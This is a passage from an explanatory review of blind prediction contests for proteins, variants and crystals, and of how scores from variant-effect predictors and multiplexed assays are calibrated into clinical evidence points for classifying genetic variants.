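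*CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects* reviews 50 challenges from the first five editions. Programs did best on variants known to cause disease, and they got better at estimating the biochemical effects of missense variants. Results were less conclusive for variants that regulate genes and for the risk of diseases influenced by many genes.

Some challenges use patients instead of assays. In one, teams received the genetic data and symptoms of families with rare diseases and ranked the variants most likely to be responsible. *An AI-based approach driven by genotypes and phenotypes* explains that the assessors scored only the cases that clinicians or researchers had already solved. These may be easier than unsolved cases, where doctors need the most help.

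CAGI's test sets are now much larger. *Toward Advanced Quantitative Prediction of Missense Variant Effects* describes four challenges from the seventh edition, with between 8,867 and 19,138 variants each. The repeated *ARSA* challenge had 8,867, about forty times as many as before. But each challenge still covers only one gene, however many variants it includes, and a program that predicts variants well in one gene may do badly in another. The assays also measure a protein's function rather than illness, and some people stay healthy with an enzyme that has half its normal activity.

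### Blind tests for crystals

The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC) has run blind tests for organic crystals since 1999. The task differs from GNoME's because entrants know the molecule and must predict how copies of it pack together in a solid. The same molecule can often pack in several ways, called polymorphs. Drug companies care because polymorphs of the same drug can dissolve differently.

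At first, entrants could submit only three structures per molecule. Hunnisett, Nyman and colleagues (2024) recount in *The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction* that in 2001 several groups correctly predicted the crystal structures of two small, rigid molecules, but nobody predicted that of a larger molecule with a rotating part. Different programs also tended to find different candidates in the early tests, which suggested that each was missing many plausible structures. By the sixth test, entrants could submit ranked lists of up to 100 structures. Longer lists reveal more about what a method can find, but a method that ranks the correct structure 80th is of little use to a chemist.

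The seventh test therefore assessed structure generation and ranking separately. Its seven targets included a copper compound, a small agrochemical and a very flexible drug candidate. Many methods reproduced the agrochemical's structures, but few groups succeeded with the more complex targets. The candidates found by some methods now largely overlapped. Two groups also predicted crystallographic disorder blind for the first time, which is encouraging because databases of inorganic crystals often miss it.

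A wrong prediction is harder to identify here than in CASP. The CCDC has released 171,679 predicted structures from the test, and laboratories have observed very few of them. Some of the others could be real polymorphs that nobody has made yet.

There seems to be no established contest of this kind for new inorganic crystals. Matbench Discovery gives every model the same test, but its answers are public and come from DFT. The 736 GNoME structures that other researchers made independently are closer to a blind test, but they don't include failed attempts. A contest could ask laboratories for the compositions of compounds they had made but not published, along with compositions they had tried and failed to make. Entrants would predict which compositions had produced compounds and whether the atoms in those compounds are ordered. Recruiting enough laboratories would probably be the main difficulty.

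### Applying a contest's results to millions of predictions

A blind contest controls data leakage by collecting predictions before the answers are public. If nobody outside the laboratory has seen an answer, it can't have reached the model during training, and developers can't tune their program to match it. This protection ends once the answers are public. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang cites a benchmark in which general-purpose AI models beat the best automated methods from early CASP rounds on the same task. Ouyang argues that these models are recalling known structures, which tests on old targets can't rule out.

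Even when a contest keeps its targets secret, a model's training data may include similar examples. CASP16's ligand targets were unpublished, but many contained chemical fragments already in the Protein Data Bank. For the RNA-Puzzles contest, Miao (2026) proposes separate categories for predictions based on known templates and predictions of new folds.

Contests also validate methods rather than individual outputs. A good score at CASP is evidence that a program usually works on proteins like the targets. It doesn't establish that any particular entry in the AlphaFold Database is right, and the databases are vastly larger than the contests:

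| Bulk predictions | Number | Nearest blind test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold Database | 241 million | 54 evaluation units (CASP16, single proteins) |
| Possible human missense variants | 71 million | About 52,700 variants in four genes (CAGI 7) |
| New stable GNoME crystals | 381,000 | None established |

If a program predicted the right fold for all 54 proteins in a random sample from the AlphaFold Database, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 5.4%, or about 13 million entries. CASP's targets, however, are not a random sample. Laboratories choose proteins that interest them and that they can solve, which leaves out many floppy ones, while the CASP17 organisers favoured proteins that are hard to predict with AlphaFold. CASP's average score could therefore overstate or understate accuracy across the database.

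A contest result is most useful for judging bulk predictions when the same program, run in the same way, produced both. Many successful CASP16 groups generated huge numbers of models per target, which would be impractical for a database of 241 million proteins. ColabFold, a server that runs AlphaFold 2, is probably a better guide to the database than the winning entry. At CASP16 it had the same median GDT as AlphaFold 3 but more low scores.

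The test also has to include enough of each kind of item. CASP found no difference in accuracy between membrane proteins and others, but it had only 15 membrane units over three rounds. Proteins with few related sequences were also rare, so CASP couldn't show how quickly accuracy falls for them. Users also need to check that the contest scored the property they care about. A high GDT, for example, is weak evidence that the side chains are accurate.

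A blind prediction contest measures only each group's average performance. To decide whether to trust a particular prediction, a user needs a confidence score that has also done well in blind tests. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) converts AlphaFold's scores for complexes into probabilities that the predicted interface reaches a given standard. It uses isotonic regression, which fits a curve from scores to observed success rates, assuming that a higher score never means a lower chance of success. The resulting probabilities are well calibrated, at least for collections in which the share of protein pairs that bind is similar to that in the data used to fit the curve.

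## Turning variant-effect scores into clinical evidence

When a clinical laboratory finds a rare missense variant in a patient, a computer prediction is often the only evidence about that variant. About 90% of the missense variants in ClinVar, a public archive of laboratories' classifications, are variants of uncertain significance (VUS), meaning the evidence is too weak to call them harmful or harmless. Doctors therefore can't use them to guide treatment. Geneticists have worked out how much weight a laboratory should give a predictor's score, and it is usually less than the developer's label suggests.

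### What AlphaMissense predicts

Because DeepMind adapted AlphaMissense from AlphaFold, the model can use the predicted structure around each amino acid. According to *AlphaMissenseR*, a paper on software for exploring the scores, DeepMind then fine-tuned the model on "weak labels" from population data. Variants seen in the population are labelled harmless, because a variant that causes severe disease rarely becomes common. Variants that nobody has observed are labelled harmful, although many of them are harmless. These labels are noisy but plentiful, and they don't depend on earlier clinical judgements.

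According to an EMBL-EBI training course, DeepMind's last step was to fit a logistic regression to clinical labels from ClinVar, which converted the raw output into a probability. DeepMind then set the cut-offs, 0.564 for "likely pathogenic" and 0.34 for "likely benign", so that 90% of the labels in each group would be correct. These cut-offs classify 57% of all possible missense variants as likely benign and 32% as likely pathogenic.

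A laboratory can't use these labels as they stand. The 90% is an average over all variants scoring above 0.564, and those scoring close to 1 raise it. It also depends on the share of harmful variants in the test set. If that share were half, 90% precision would mean that harmful variants passed the cut-off nine times as often as harmless ones. With the same pass rates, if 4.41% of variants were harmful, an estimate explained below, 29% of those passing would be harmful.

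Laboratories also reserve the term "likely pathogenic" for conclusions that combine several kinds of evidence. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification* compares the model's labels with clinical classifications of 5,845 variants. AlphaMissense labeled 1,352 (86%) of the 1,576 pathogenic variants "likely pathogenic". But it gave a definite label to about 3,680 of the 4,085 variants classified as uncertain under the clinical rules. Many of those labels may be right, but there isn't yet enough other evidence to tell which.

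### Evidence measured in points

Most laboratories follow rules that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) published in 2015. The rules sort variants into five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain, likely benign and benign. A laboratory collects evidence on the patient's symptoms, whether the variant accompanies the disease in the family, how common the variant is in the population, how it behaves in laboratory assays, and what computer programs predict. It then rates each item as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. Computational evidence has the code PP3 if it suggests the variant is harmful and BP4 if it suggests the variant is harmless. Under the 2015 rules, it could count only as supporting, the lowest strength.

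Sean Tavtigian and colleagues turned these rules into arithmetic in 2018. They used Bayes' theorem in its odds form, where the odds of something with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*):

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a variant is pathogenic before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence occurs with pathogenic variants than with benign ones. In the 2018 version, very strong evidence has a likelihood ratio of 350, and each lower level's ratio is the square root of the one above it. Slides by Laner (2026) give the resulting values as 18.7 for strong, 4.33 for moderate and 2.08 for supporting evidence.

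Multiplying likelihood ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so laboratories can add up points instead. Supporting evidence counts for 1 point, moderate 2, strong 4 and very strong 8, and evidence that a variant is harmless counts for negative points. A total of *k* points corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 350^(*k*/8). Mayo Clinic (2026) teaches that a variant with 0 to 5 points is uncertain, one with 6 to 9 is likely pathogenic, and one with 10 or more is pathogenic.

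Tavtigian's group assumed that a variant has a 10% chance of being pathogenic before any evidence is considered, which means odds of 1 to 9. One strong and one moderate piece of evidence multiply those odds by 18.7 × 4.33, or about 81. The odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, which is the threshold for likely pathogenic.

The multiplication is valid only if each piece of evidence adds new information. Many predictors score a variant as harmful partly because it lies in a critical region of the protein. The ACMG/AMP rules also give points for that location, so a laboratory that counts both in full partly counts the same fact twice.

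### From a score to a likelihood ratio

In 2022 Vikas Pejaver and colleagues calibrated 13 predictors for ClinGen, a consortium that sets standards for interpreting genetic variants. They worked out how many points to assign to different scores.

The predictors were calibrated on control variants whose classification was already known. *Using genomic technology to transform how genetics is used to diagnose* (Fayer, 2025) describes these controls as missense variants from ClinVar that occurred at a frequency below 1% and that the predictors' developers had not used for training. Variants of uncertain significance were excluded. The calibration used variants from 2019, and a later check used variants from 2020. Together the two sets had 20,948 variants from 2,711 genes. Some of the ClinVar labels may rest partly on computer predictions, which would make the predictors look better than they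 are.

The next step was to estimate the prior. ClinVar's share of pathogenic variants is a biased estimate because laboratories don't submit a random sample. Chen (2025), in *Advancing Variant Interpretation*, explains that Pejaver's group compared known pathogenic variants with those in gnomAD, a catalogue of variants found in the general population. Their algorithm, DistCurve, tries different values for the share of gnomAD variants that are pathogenic. For a guess of 5%, it takes the 5% that look most like known pathogenic variants and measures how closely the two groups match. If the guess is too high, harmless variants enter the selection and the match gets worse. The best match was at 4.41%, less than half the earlier assumption.

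The researchers then calculated a local likelihood ratio for each score by moving a window along the scale. Within the window, they compared the share of all pathogenic controls with the share of all benign controls:

local likelihood ratio at score *s* = density of pathogenic controls at *s* / density of benign controls at *s*

Suppose there are 5,000 pathogenic and 10,000 benign controls, and one score window contains 200 of the pathogenic and 20 of the benign ones. The window holds 4% of the pathogenic controls and 0.2% of the benign ones, so the likelihood ratio is 20. With a prior of 4.41%, a variant with a score in this window has a 48% chance of being pathogenic. This is lower than the 91% of controls in the window that are pathogenic, because pathogenic variants make up a third of all the controls, far more than the prior of 4.41%.

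Finally, they converted the posterior probabilities into score intervals, one for each strength of evidence. To allow for chance, they redrew the controls at random many times and set each threshold at the cautious end of the resulting range.

With the lower prior, evidence has to be stronger to count for the same number of points. For 6 points to still mean a 90% probability that a variant is pathogenic, the likelihood ratio required for very strong evidence has to rise from 350 to about 1,130, and the ratios for weaker evidence have to rise too.

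| Strength | Points | Likelihood ratio, 10% prior | Likelihood ratio, 4.41% prior | Posterior from this evidence alone, 4.41% prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 | 2.4 | 10% |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.33 | 5.8 | 21% |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 | 34 | 61% |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 | 1,130 | 98% |

A "strong" score leaves a 39% chance that the variant is harmless. The laboratory needs at least 2 more points from another source, such as an assay, to call the variant likely pathogenic.

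Researchers don't all use the same prior. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* calibrates AlphaMissense and a newer model using the older 10% prior and the constant 350. With these settings, a score can count as strong evidence at a likelihood ratio of 18.7. If the true prior is 4.41%, a variant with that ratio has only a 46% chance of being pathogenic, so a laboratory should check which prior a published threshold assumes.

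Four of the 13 predictors (BayesDel, MutPred2, REVEL and VEST4) reached strong evidence for pathogenicity and at least moderate evidence for benignity. For REVEL, a score of 0.932 or more is strong evidence for pathogenicity, while a score from 0.291 to 0.643 adds no points toward pathogenicity or benignity. In response, ClinGen changed its recommendations to allow PP3 to count for up to 4 points.

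### AlphaMissense, ESM1b and VARITY

*Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification* (Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method and controls to three newer predictors. One, ESM1b, is a language model trained on protein sequences, and its lower scores mean more damage. Another, VARITY_R, is a version of VARITY trained only on rare variants. Its training data included ClinVar, but the published score for each variant comes from a copy of the model that was not trained on that variant.

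| Points | AlphaMissense | ESM1b | VARITY_R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +4 (strong) | 0.990 or more | −24.0 or less | 0.965 or more |
| +3 | 0.972 to 0.989 | −23.9 to −14.0 | 0.915 to 0.964 |
| +2 (moderate) | 0.906 to 0.971 | −13.9 to −12.2 | 0.842 to 0.914 |
| +1 (supporting) | 0.792 to 0.905 | −12.1 to −10.7 | 0.675 to 0.841 |
| 0 | 0.170 to 0.791 | −10.6 to −6.4 | 0.252 to 0.674 |
| −1 (supporting) | 0.100 to 0.169 | −6.3 to −3.2 | 0.117 to 0.251 |
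| −2 (moderate) | 0.071 to 0.099 | −3.1 to 8.7 | 0.064 to 0.116 |
| −3 | 0.070 or less | 8.8 or more | 0.037 to 0.063 |
| −4 (strong) | Not reached | Not reached | 0.036 or less |

AlphaMissense labels a variant likely pathogenic if it scores above DeepMind's cut-off of 0.564, but variants scoring between 0.564 and 0.792 get no points. A variant needs a score of at least 0.792 to get 1 point and 0.990 to get 4. Variants labelled likely benign also get no points if they score between 0.170 and 0.34. A score at ESM1b's default cut-off of −7.5 gets no points either.

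All three predictors can reach strong evidence for pathogenicity, but ESM1b's threshold of −24.0 has little practical use because no variant in the 2020 test set scored that low. AlphaMissense and VARITY_R did somewhat better than the older tools in their strong intervals, though these contained few variants. Bergquist and colleagues found at best a modest improvement over the four predictors that ClinGen already recommended.

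They also tried to calibrate EVE, a model that learns from the evolution of related proteins, but gave up. EVE had no scores for about half the benign controls, and the genes it left out had an unusual ratio of pathogenic to benign variants. The thresholds looked reasonable, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they would apply to other genes.

Bergquist and colleagues object to the common view that no predictor can yet support a diagnosis alone. They consider this an unfair test because, under the clinical rules, almost no single kind of evidence can settle a case. The one exception they mention is evidence that a variant is too common in the population to cause a rare disease.

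### How often patients have a strong score

After ClinGen raised the limit on PP3, some laboratories worried that too many variants would qualify as strong evidence. Stenton, Pejaver and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations*, counted the variants at each evidence strength in the genomes of 300 people with suspected rare diseases. The typical patient had about 75 rare missense variants in genes linked to disease. The table gives the median count per patient at each strength, with a range where the four recommended predictors differed.

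| Evidence from the predictor | Variants per patient |
| --- | --- |
| Strong, pathogenic | 1 |
| Moderate, pathogenic | 3 to 5 |
| Supporting, pathogenic | 3 to 5 |
| None | 17.5 to 19 |
| Any strength, benign | 41 to 49 |

No patient had more than four strong variants with any of the predictors, so the predictors are useful for narrowing a search, but a strong variant is often not the cause of the disease. ClinVar had classifications for 54% to 72% of the strong variants, depending on the predictor. Of these, laboratories had called 12% to 29% pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Most of the rest were uncertain or disputed, and 7% to 10% were benign or likely benign.

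Variants with moderate or strong scores were also more common in genes for recessive diseases, where a person with one damaged copy usually stays healthy. Such a variant can damage the protein, as predicted, without explaining the patient's illness.

The thresholds apply only to genes in which missense variants are known to cause disease. Across all genes, Stenton and colleagues put the prior at about 1%. With that prior, a likelihood ratio of 34 would give a posterior of 25%, compared with 61% in disease genes. Researchers looking for new disease genes therefore can't assume that "strong" has its clinical meaning.

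Stenton and colleagues also advise laboratories to choose one predictor before seeing any scores. With more than 400 predictors available, a laboratory that looked at several could nearly always find one that agreed with its suspicion. To limit double counting, they cap the combined weight of PP3 and evidence that the variant lies in a critical region at strong (4 points).

### One threshold for thousands of genes

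Pejaver's group pooled controls from all disease genes because most genes have too few to be calibrated separately. The resulting thresholds are right on average but can be wrong for a particular gene.

AlphaMissense has done badly on some genes. *Genetic variant classification by predicted protein structure* tested 37 variants of *IRF6* in zebrafish that lacked the gene. Eighteen variants restored normal development and so appeared harmless, but AlphaMissense classified 15 of them as pathogenic, along with all 19 harmful variants, so its labels hardly distinguished the two groups.

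*Making sense of missense*, a review of variant predictors, explains that *CPA1* variants that reduce the enzyme's normal activity are typically harmless, while some that give it a new, damaging effect can cause pancreatitis. AlphaMissense often classifies the activity-reducing variants as pathogenic. Moving the cut-off wouldn't help much here, because the model may be correctly detecting a loss of activity that doesn't cause disease.

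Tejura and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration of variant effect predictors on genome-wide data masks heterogeneous performance*, looked for mismatches between genome-wide and single-gene error rates in 3,668 disease genes. For each score interval, they compared the share of controls that the predictor got wrong across all genes with the share it got wrong in each gene. In REVEL's supporting pathogenic interval, for example, 26% of the controls across all genes were benign, but in *BRCA1*, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer, 38% were (31 of 82). Tejura and colleagues called an interval with such a mismatch "discordant".

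Only about 10% of REVEL's intervals had enough controls to be tested, and 73% of those were discordant. For BayesDel, 72% of the testable intervals were discordant. Of the VUS in these genes, 24% had REVEL scores in a discordant interval and 20% had BayesDel scores in one. In the abstract of a University of Washington thesis that includes the study, Fayer writes that current calibration gives inappropriate evidence for "up to 75% of variants". The study supports a much smaller claim, because its closest figure to 75% is a share of testable intervals, not of variants.

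Even the 73% is probably too high, because the test makes discordance easier to find than agreement. An interval with one or two controls could count as discordant, while agreement required between 5 and 83 controls, depending on the predictor and the strength of the evidence. In REVEL's moderate pathogenic interval, for example, 10.75% of controls are wrong across all genes, and agreement requires 15 controls. A gene with exactly this error rate but only five controls would have a 43% chance of at least one wrong control, which would make the interval count as discordant. If all five were right, the interval would count as having too little data.

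Tejura and colleagues also examined 78 better-studied genes in which ACMG recommends reporting harmful variants even when doctors were looking for something else. About 50% of the testable intervals in these genes were discordant. That isn't clear evidence of a problem either, because the test compares each gene with an average. With plenty of controls, the estimate for a gene that truly matched the average would still exceed it about half the time.

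The best evidence comes from individual genes with many controls. In *MSH2*, which is linked to bowel cancer, REVEL separates pathogenic from benign variants well but gives both groups unusually high scores. The score interval that should count as supporting evidence of harm contains far more benign controls than pathogenic ones, so a laboratory using the standard thresholds would add a point when it should subtract one. In *ENG*, a gene for a blood vessel disorder, the scores are too low. The objection is therefore sound, although the study doesn't establish how many genes have this problem.

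### Calibrating by gene and by protein domain

ClinGen's calibration group accepted that a gene with enough controls should have its own thresholds, and some expert panels have set such thresholds. The panel for *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* recalibrated BayesDel after finding that its scores were too high in both genes.

Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026), in *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*, automated the process. They first estimated a separate prior for each of 648 genes. The priors ranged from almost zero to 32%, with a median of 5%. These differences matter because a likelihood ratio of 34 gives a posterior of 94% in a gene with a 32% prior but only 25% in a gene with a 1% prior. The estimated priors are uncertain, and for many genes they differed markedly from those produced by other methods.

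With few controls, the sliding window is unreliable. The researchers therefore simulated genes with known answers and compared 11 ways of fitting curves that convert scores to probabilities. Simple curves with a fixed shape did best when controls were scarce, and more flexible methods did better with more controls. Chen and colleagues chose the most suitable method for each gene and accepted a calibration if its average error was at most 1 point. For 132 genes, they could calibrate at least one predictor to this standard. These are only 3% of disease genes, but laboratories test them often, and their median number of missense VUS in ClinVar is 565, compared with 28 for a typical disease gene.

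For *MSH2*, the new thresholds gave evidence in the right direction for 93% of controls, up from 53%. Results across all genes were less striking. The table shows how often a gene's own thresholds matched the intended strengths of evidence better than the genome-wide ones did.

| Predictor | Gene's own thresholds better | Tied | Genome-wide thresholds better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REVEL | 65 | 10 | 26 |
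| MutPred2 | 51 | 20 | 34 |
| AlphaMissense | 47 | 17 | 34 |

The advantage for AlphaMissense was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.091).

Genes with too few controls need some form of pooling. Chen and colleagues divided proteins into domains and grouped domains with similar score distributions, even if they came from different genes. Each distribution includes the score of every possible missense variant in the domain, so this step needs no clinical labels. They then calibrated each group using its pooled controls. This covered more than 2,600 genes.

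In an earlier version in Fayer's thesis, with 27 groups, the same AlphaMissense score can mean different things in different groups. A variant at 0.7 is probably benign in one group where nearly every variant scores high, but 0.7 is usually evidence of harm in a group with a more even spread of scores.

Grouping by domain also has drawbacks. With REVEL, it increased the share of benign controls that received benign evidence by 8.5 percentage points. But among pathogenic controls, the share that received pathogenic evidence fell by 11.4 points, and the share that received benign evidence rose by 3.2 points. A laboratory that worries most about missing a harmful variant might not accept this trade-off.

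Chen and colleagues also checked their thresholds on variants that ClinGen's expert panels could classify without any predictor, so the labels didn't depend on predictions. With REVEL, gene-specific thresholds did at least as well as genome-wide ones in 12 of 16 genes. Domain-based thresholds did better in 7 of 14, which is no clear advantage. When the researchers replaced the panels' computational evidence with gene-specific REVEL evidence, the number of uncertain variants fell from 135 to 103, and none switched between pathogenic and benign. Having fewer VUS is useful only if the new classifications are correct, which this comparison doesn't show.

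For now, the evidence favours gene-specific thresholds for genes with enough controls. For other genes, the choice between domain-based and genome-wide thresholds is less clear. *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions* proposes calibrating individual positions in a protein. A single position has even fewer controls than a gene, so any such method has to use data from similar positions elsewhere.

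### The revised rules and newer predictors

ACMG, AMP, ClinGen and the College of American Pathologists are replacing the 2015 rules with SVC v4.0, which makes the points system official. The draft also divides variants of uncertain significance (VUS) into high, middle and low. As of late 2026, the draft still appears to be in testing, and ClinGen's pilot calculator carries a warning against clinical use.

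In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues describe a trial in which specialists classified 30 variants. Each variant received about 26 classifications. For 28 of the 30, more than 90% of the specialists agreed on whether the variant was on the pathogenic side, uncertain or on the benign side.

One missense variant in the trial reached 8 points, enough for likely pathogenic, on what the poster calls "predict data only". All 25 specialists who classified this variant arrived at likely pathogenic, though 8% disagreed with the result. Another variant became likely benign on a single negative point from the same kind of data. All 26 specialists who classified it reached that class by following the rules, but 42% thought it was wrong. If "predict data only" means computer predictions alone, the draft would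 give predictors twice the weight that PP3 currently allows. The phrase may also cover other evidence, such as a known harmful variant at the same position.

Newer predictors may make scores more comparable across genes before any calibration. Fayer points to popEVE, which adjusts its scores for how much each gene varies in the human population. If the adjustment works, a given score should mean roughly the same thing in every gene, and a genome-wide threshold would be easier to defend. But the ACMG/AMP rules already treat population frequency as a separate kind of evidence. Bergquist and colleagues declined to calibrate predictors that rely heavily on the frequency of individual variants, partly to avoid counting the same evidence twice. It isn't clear how far that concern applies to popEVE, which uses frequencies to compare whole genes.

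DeepMind's AlphaGenome covers variants that missense predictors don't, including those in non-coding DNA that regulates genes. It takes a million letters of DNA as input and predicts how a change would affect gene regulation. According to *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026), the developers acknowledge that its scores have no calibrated threshold and that calibration might differ between types of variant. Many users set their own cut-offs, much as users of missense predictors did before 2022. The PP3 and BP4 thresholds described here can't be used instead, because they come entirely from missense variants.

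## Laboratory assays that measure thousands of variants at once

Even the highest AlphaMissense score leaves a variant 2 points short of "likely pathogenic". A multiplexed assay of variant effect (MAVE) can supply the missing evidence for thousands of variants of a gene in one experiment.

### From a library of variants to a score

Researchers start by making a library, a mixture of DNA molecules that each carry a different change to the same gene. They put the library into cells, ideally with only one variant per cell. Then they separate the cells with working versions of the protein from those with broken ones. If the cells need the protein to survive, the ones with broken versions gradually die out. For other proteins, researchers have to link the protein's function to growth or fluorescence. In some assays, growth instead indicates a broken protein. *Why variant effect predictors and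 multiplexed assays agree and disagree* (Livesey and Marsh, 2026) describes an assay of *MSH2*, a DNA repair gene, that used a drug toxic to cells with working repair, so the cells with damaged *MSH2* grew best.

Finally, researchers sequence the DNA from before and after selection and count how often each variant appears. The counts below are invented. The reference is a group of synonymous variants, which change the DNA but not the protein.

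| | Reads before selection | Reads after selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variant | 400 | 50 |
| Reference | 10,000 | 20,000 |

score = log₂ [(50 / 20,000) / (400 / 10,000)] = log₂ 0.0625 = −4

The variant became 16 times rarer relative to the reference. Raw scores depend on how long the selection lasted, so researchers usually rescale them. In *Characterizing glucokinase variant mechanisms using a multiplexed abundance assay*, the typical synonymous variant scores 1 and the typical nonsense variant, which cuts the protein short, scores 0. If nonsense variants in the invented experiment had a raw score of −5, the variant's raw score of −4 would become (−4 + 5) / 5 = 0.2.

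Chance in the read counts gives the raw score a standard error of about

√(1/400 + 1/50 + 1/10,000 + 1/20,000) / ln 2 ≈ 0.22

which is 0.04 on the rescaled version. With a tenth as many reads, the rescaled error would be 0.14, and the variant's true score could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5. Real errors are larger, because cells also vary for reasons unrelated to the variant. Researchers therefore repeat the whole experiment and check how widely the synonymous variants spread, since they should nearly all score about 1. In *An integrated, scaled approach to resolve TSC2 variants of uncertain significance*, 362 synonymous variants had a standard deviation of 0.096. Of the 8,891 missense variants, 14% had low scores, 65% had normal ones, and 21% were too close to call.

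### Deep mutational scans, abundance assays and genome editing

Deep mutational scanning is the general name for MAVEs that focus on changes to a protein. Researchers usually give the cells an extra copy of the gene and try all 19 alternative amino acids at each position. Changing a single DNA letter can produce only about 30% of these swaps.

Abundance assays are deep mutational scans that measure how much of the protein each cell contains. Many harmful variants make a protein unfold, and cells tend to destroy unfolded proteins. The most common version is VAMP-seq, which *A mutational atlas for Parkin proteostasis* used on a protein linked to Parkinson's disease. The researchers fused each variant to a green fluorescent protein and inserted it at a fixed place in the genome of human cells. A machine sorted the cells into four bins by the ratio of green to red fluorescence, with red as a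 control for differences between cells. Sequencing then showed which bins each variant's cells were in. Scores from repeated experiments correlated at 0.96 to 0.99.

In saturation genome editing (SGE), researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make single-letter changes to a gene at its normal place in the genome. SGE can detect variants that disrupt splicing, the step in which cells cut non-coding stretches, called introns, out of the RNA copy of a gene. Most other MAVEs can't, because the extra copy of the gene they use usually has no introns.

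The founding example is a 2018 map of *BRCA1* by Findlay and colleagues, which *Predicting RNA splicing from DNA sequence using Pangolin* summarises. They tested 3,893 single-letter changes, 96.5% of those possible in 13 exons (the coding stretches) and nearby parts of the introns. They used HAP1, a human cell line that dies without working BRCA1 and has only one copy of each gene, so a healthy second copy can't mask the damage. Each variant's score reflected how much it declined over time. In *Saturation genome editing of BARD1 resolves VUS* (2025), Woo, Casadei and colleagues measured RNA as well as survival for 8,818 changes in *BARD1*, whose protein works with BRCA1. Measuring both helps distinguish variants that reduce the RNA from those that damage the protein itself.

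HAP1 cells depend on only about 2,000 genes, according to Fayer, and most known disease genes are not among them. One solution is to edit induced pluripotent stem cells, which researchers can turn into other cell types. *Editing stem cell genomes at scale to measure variant effects* describes this approach for *MYBPC3*, a heart muscle gene. Stem cells have two copies of the gene, so the researchers first attached a green tag to one copy and added a small deletion that stopped CRISPR from cutting it again. They then edited the variants and a red tag into the other copy. After turning the cells into heart muscle, they sorted them by the ratio of red to green, using the green copy as a built-in control. Fayer introduced 496 variants into *MYBPC3* and 498 into *POLG*, far fewer than in the *BRCA1* map.

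The largest single survey measures only protein abundance. Beltran, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Site-saturation mutagenesis of 500 human protein domains*, built a library of 1.2 million variants in 1,248 protein domains. They fused each variant to a fragment of an enzyme that cells need, so that cells with more of the domain grew faster. After quality filtering, they had scores for 563,534 variants in 522 domains, of which 503 were human.

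Loss of abundance was common among pathogenic variants but did not reliably distinguish them from benign ones. Of 621 known pathogenic variants, 380 (61%) detectably destabilised their domain, but so did 129 of 322 benign variants (40%). Strong destabilisation was a better sign of harm. It occurred in 303 pathogenic and 50 benign variants, making it about three times as common among pathogenic variants, a ratio that would count only as supporting evidence under the clinical rules. The link also varied between proteins. Abundance perfectly separated harmful from harmless variants in one domain of FHL1, a muscle protein, but many MECP2 variants that cause Rett syndrome leave the protein's abundance nearly normal. They probably stop it from binding DNA.

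### How an assay result becomes clinical evidence

The 2015 clinical rules allowed results from "well-established" assays to count as strong evidence, with the code PS3 for harm and BS3 for normal function. But the rules didn't specify how to validate an assay. Fayer recounts that in 2019 Brnich and colleagues introduced a procedure based on control variants that laboratories had already classified. It produces a likelihood ratio called OddsPath:

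OddsPath = [*P*₂ / (1 − *P*₂)] / [*P*₁ / (1 − *P*₁)]

where *P*₁ is the share of all controls that are pathogenic and *P*₂ is the share among controls with a particular assay result.

Suppose an assay includes 40 pathogenic and 20 benign controls, and 38 of the pathogenic controls and one of the benign controls give abnormal results. The odds that a control is pathogenic are 2 to 1 overall and 38 to 1 among the abnormal results, so the OddsPath, which is the ratio of the two, is 19. That just exceeds 18.7, the threshold for strong evidence if the prior probability that a variant is pathogenic is 10%. If a second benign control had given an abnormal result, the OddsPath would have been 9.5, which is only moderate evidence. With the lower prior of 4.41% used for predictors, even 19 would be moderate. MAVEs have an advantage over older assays because one experiment can include many controls,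 if enough variants in the gene already have reliable classifications.

OddsPath also gives the same weight to every variant on one side of a cut-off, however extreme its score. Tejura, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance*, use a newer method, ExCALIBR. It fits curves to the scores of pathogenic, benign, synonymous and general-population variants, estimates a prior for each gene, and gives more points to more extreme scores. Its evidence agreed with the classifications of 97.9% of controls, compared with 93.6% for the original assay categories. However, it left 20.3% of VUS with no evidence from the assay, compared with 6.8% for the original categories.

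### Reclassifying uncertain variants in 40 genes

Fayer and colleagues had earlier combined published assay results with a testing laboratory's clinical evidence. They could reclassify 49% of the VUS in *BRCA1*, 69% in *TP53* and 15% in *PTEN*.

In the much larger 2026 study, Tejura and colleagues measured 62,215 variants in 10 genes and added 68 published data sets for another 30 genes, bringing the total to 255,354 variants. They then classified variants using only assay results and a predictor, usually REVEL.

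To test this, they applied it to 10,228 variants that ClinVar already lists as pathogenic or benign. About 69% kept their classification, 30% became uncertain, and 67 variants (0.66%) received the opposite classification. The error rate is still low, about 0.94%, if the uncertain variants are excluded, but 62 of the 67 errors were pathogenic variants that the method called benign. This is usually the more dangerous mistake, because a patient may miss screening or treatment.

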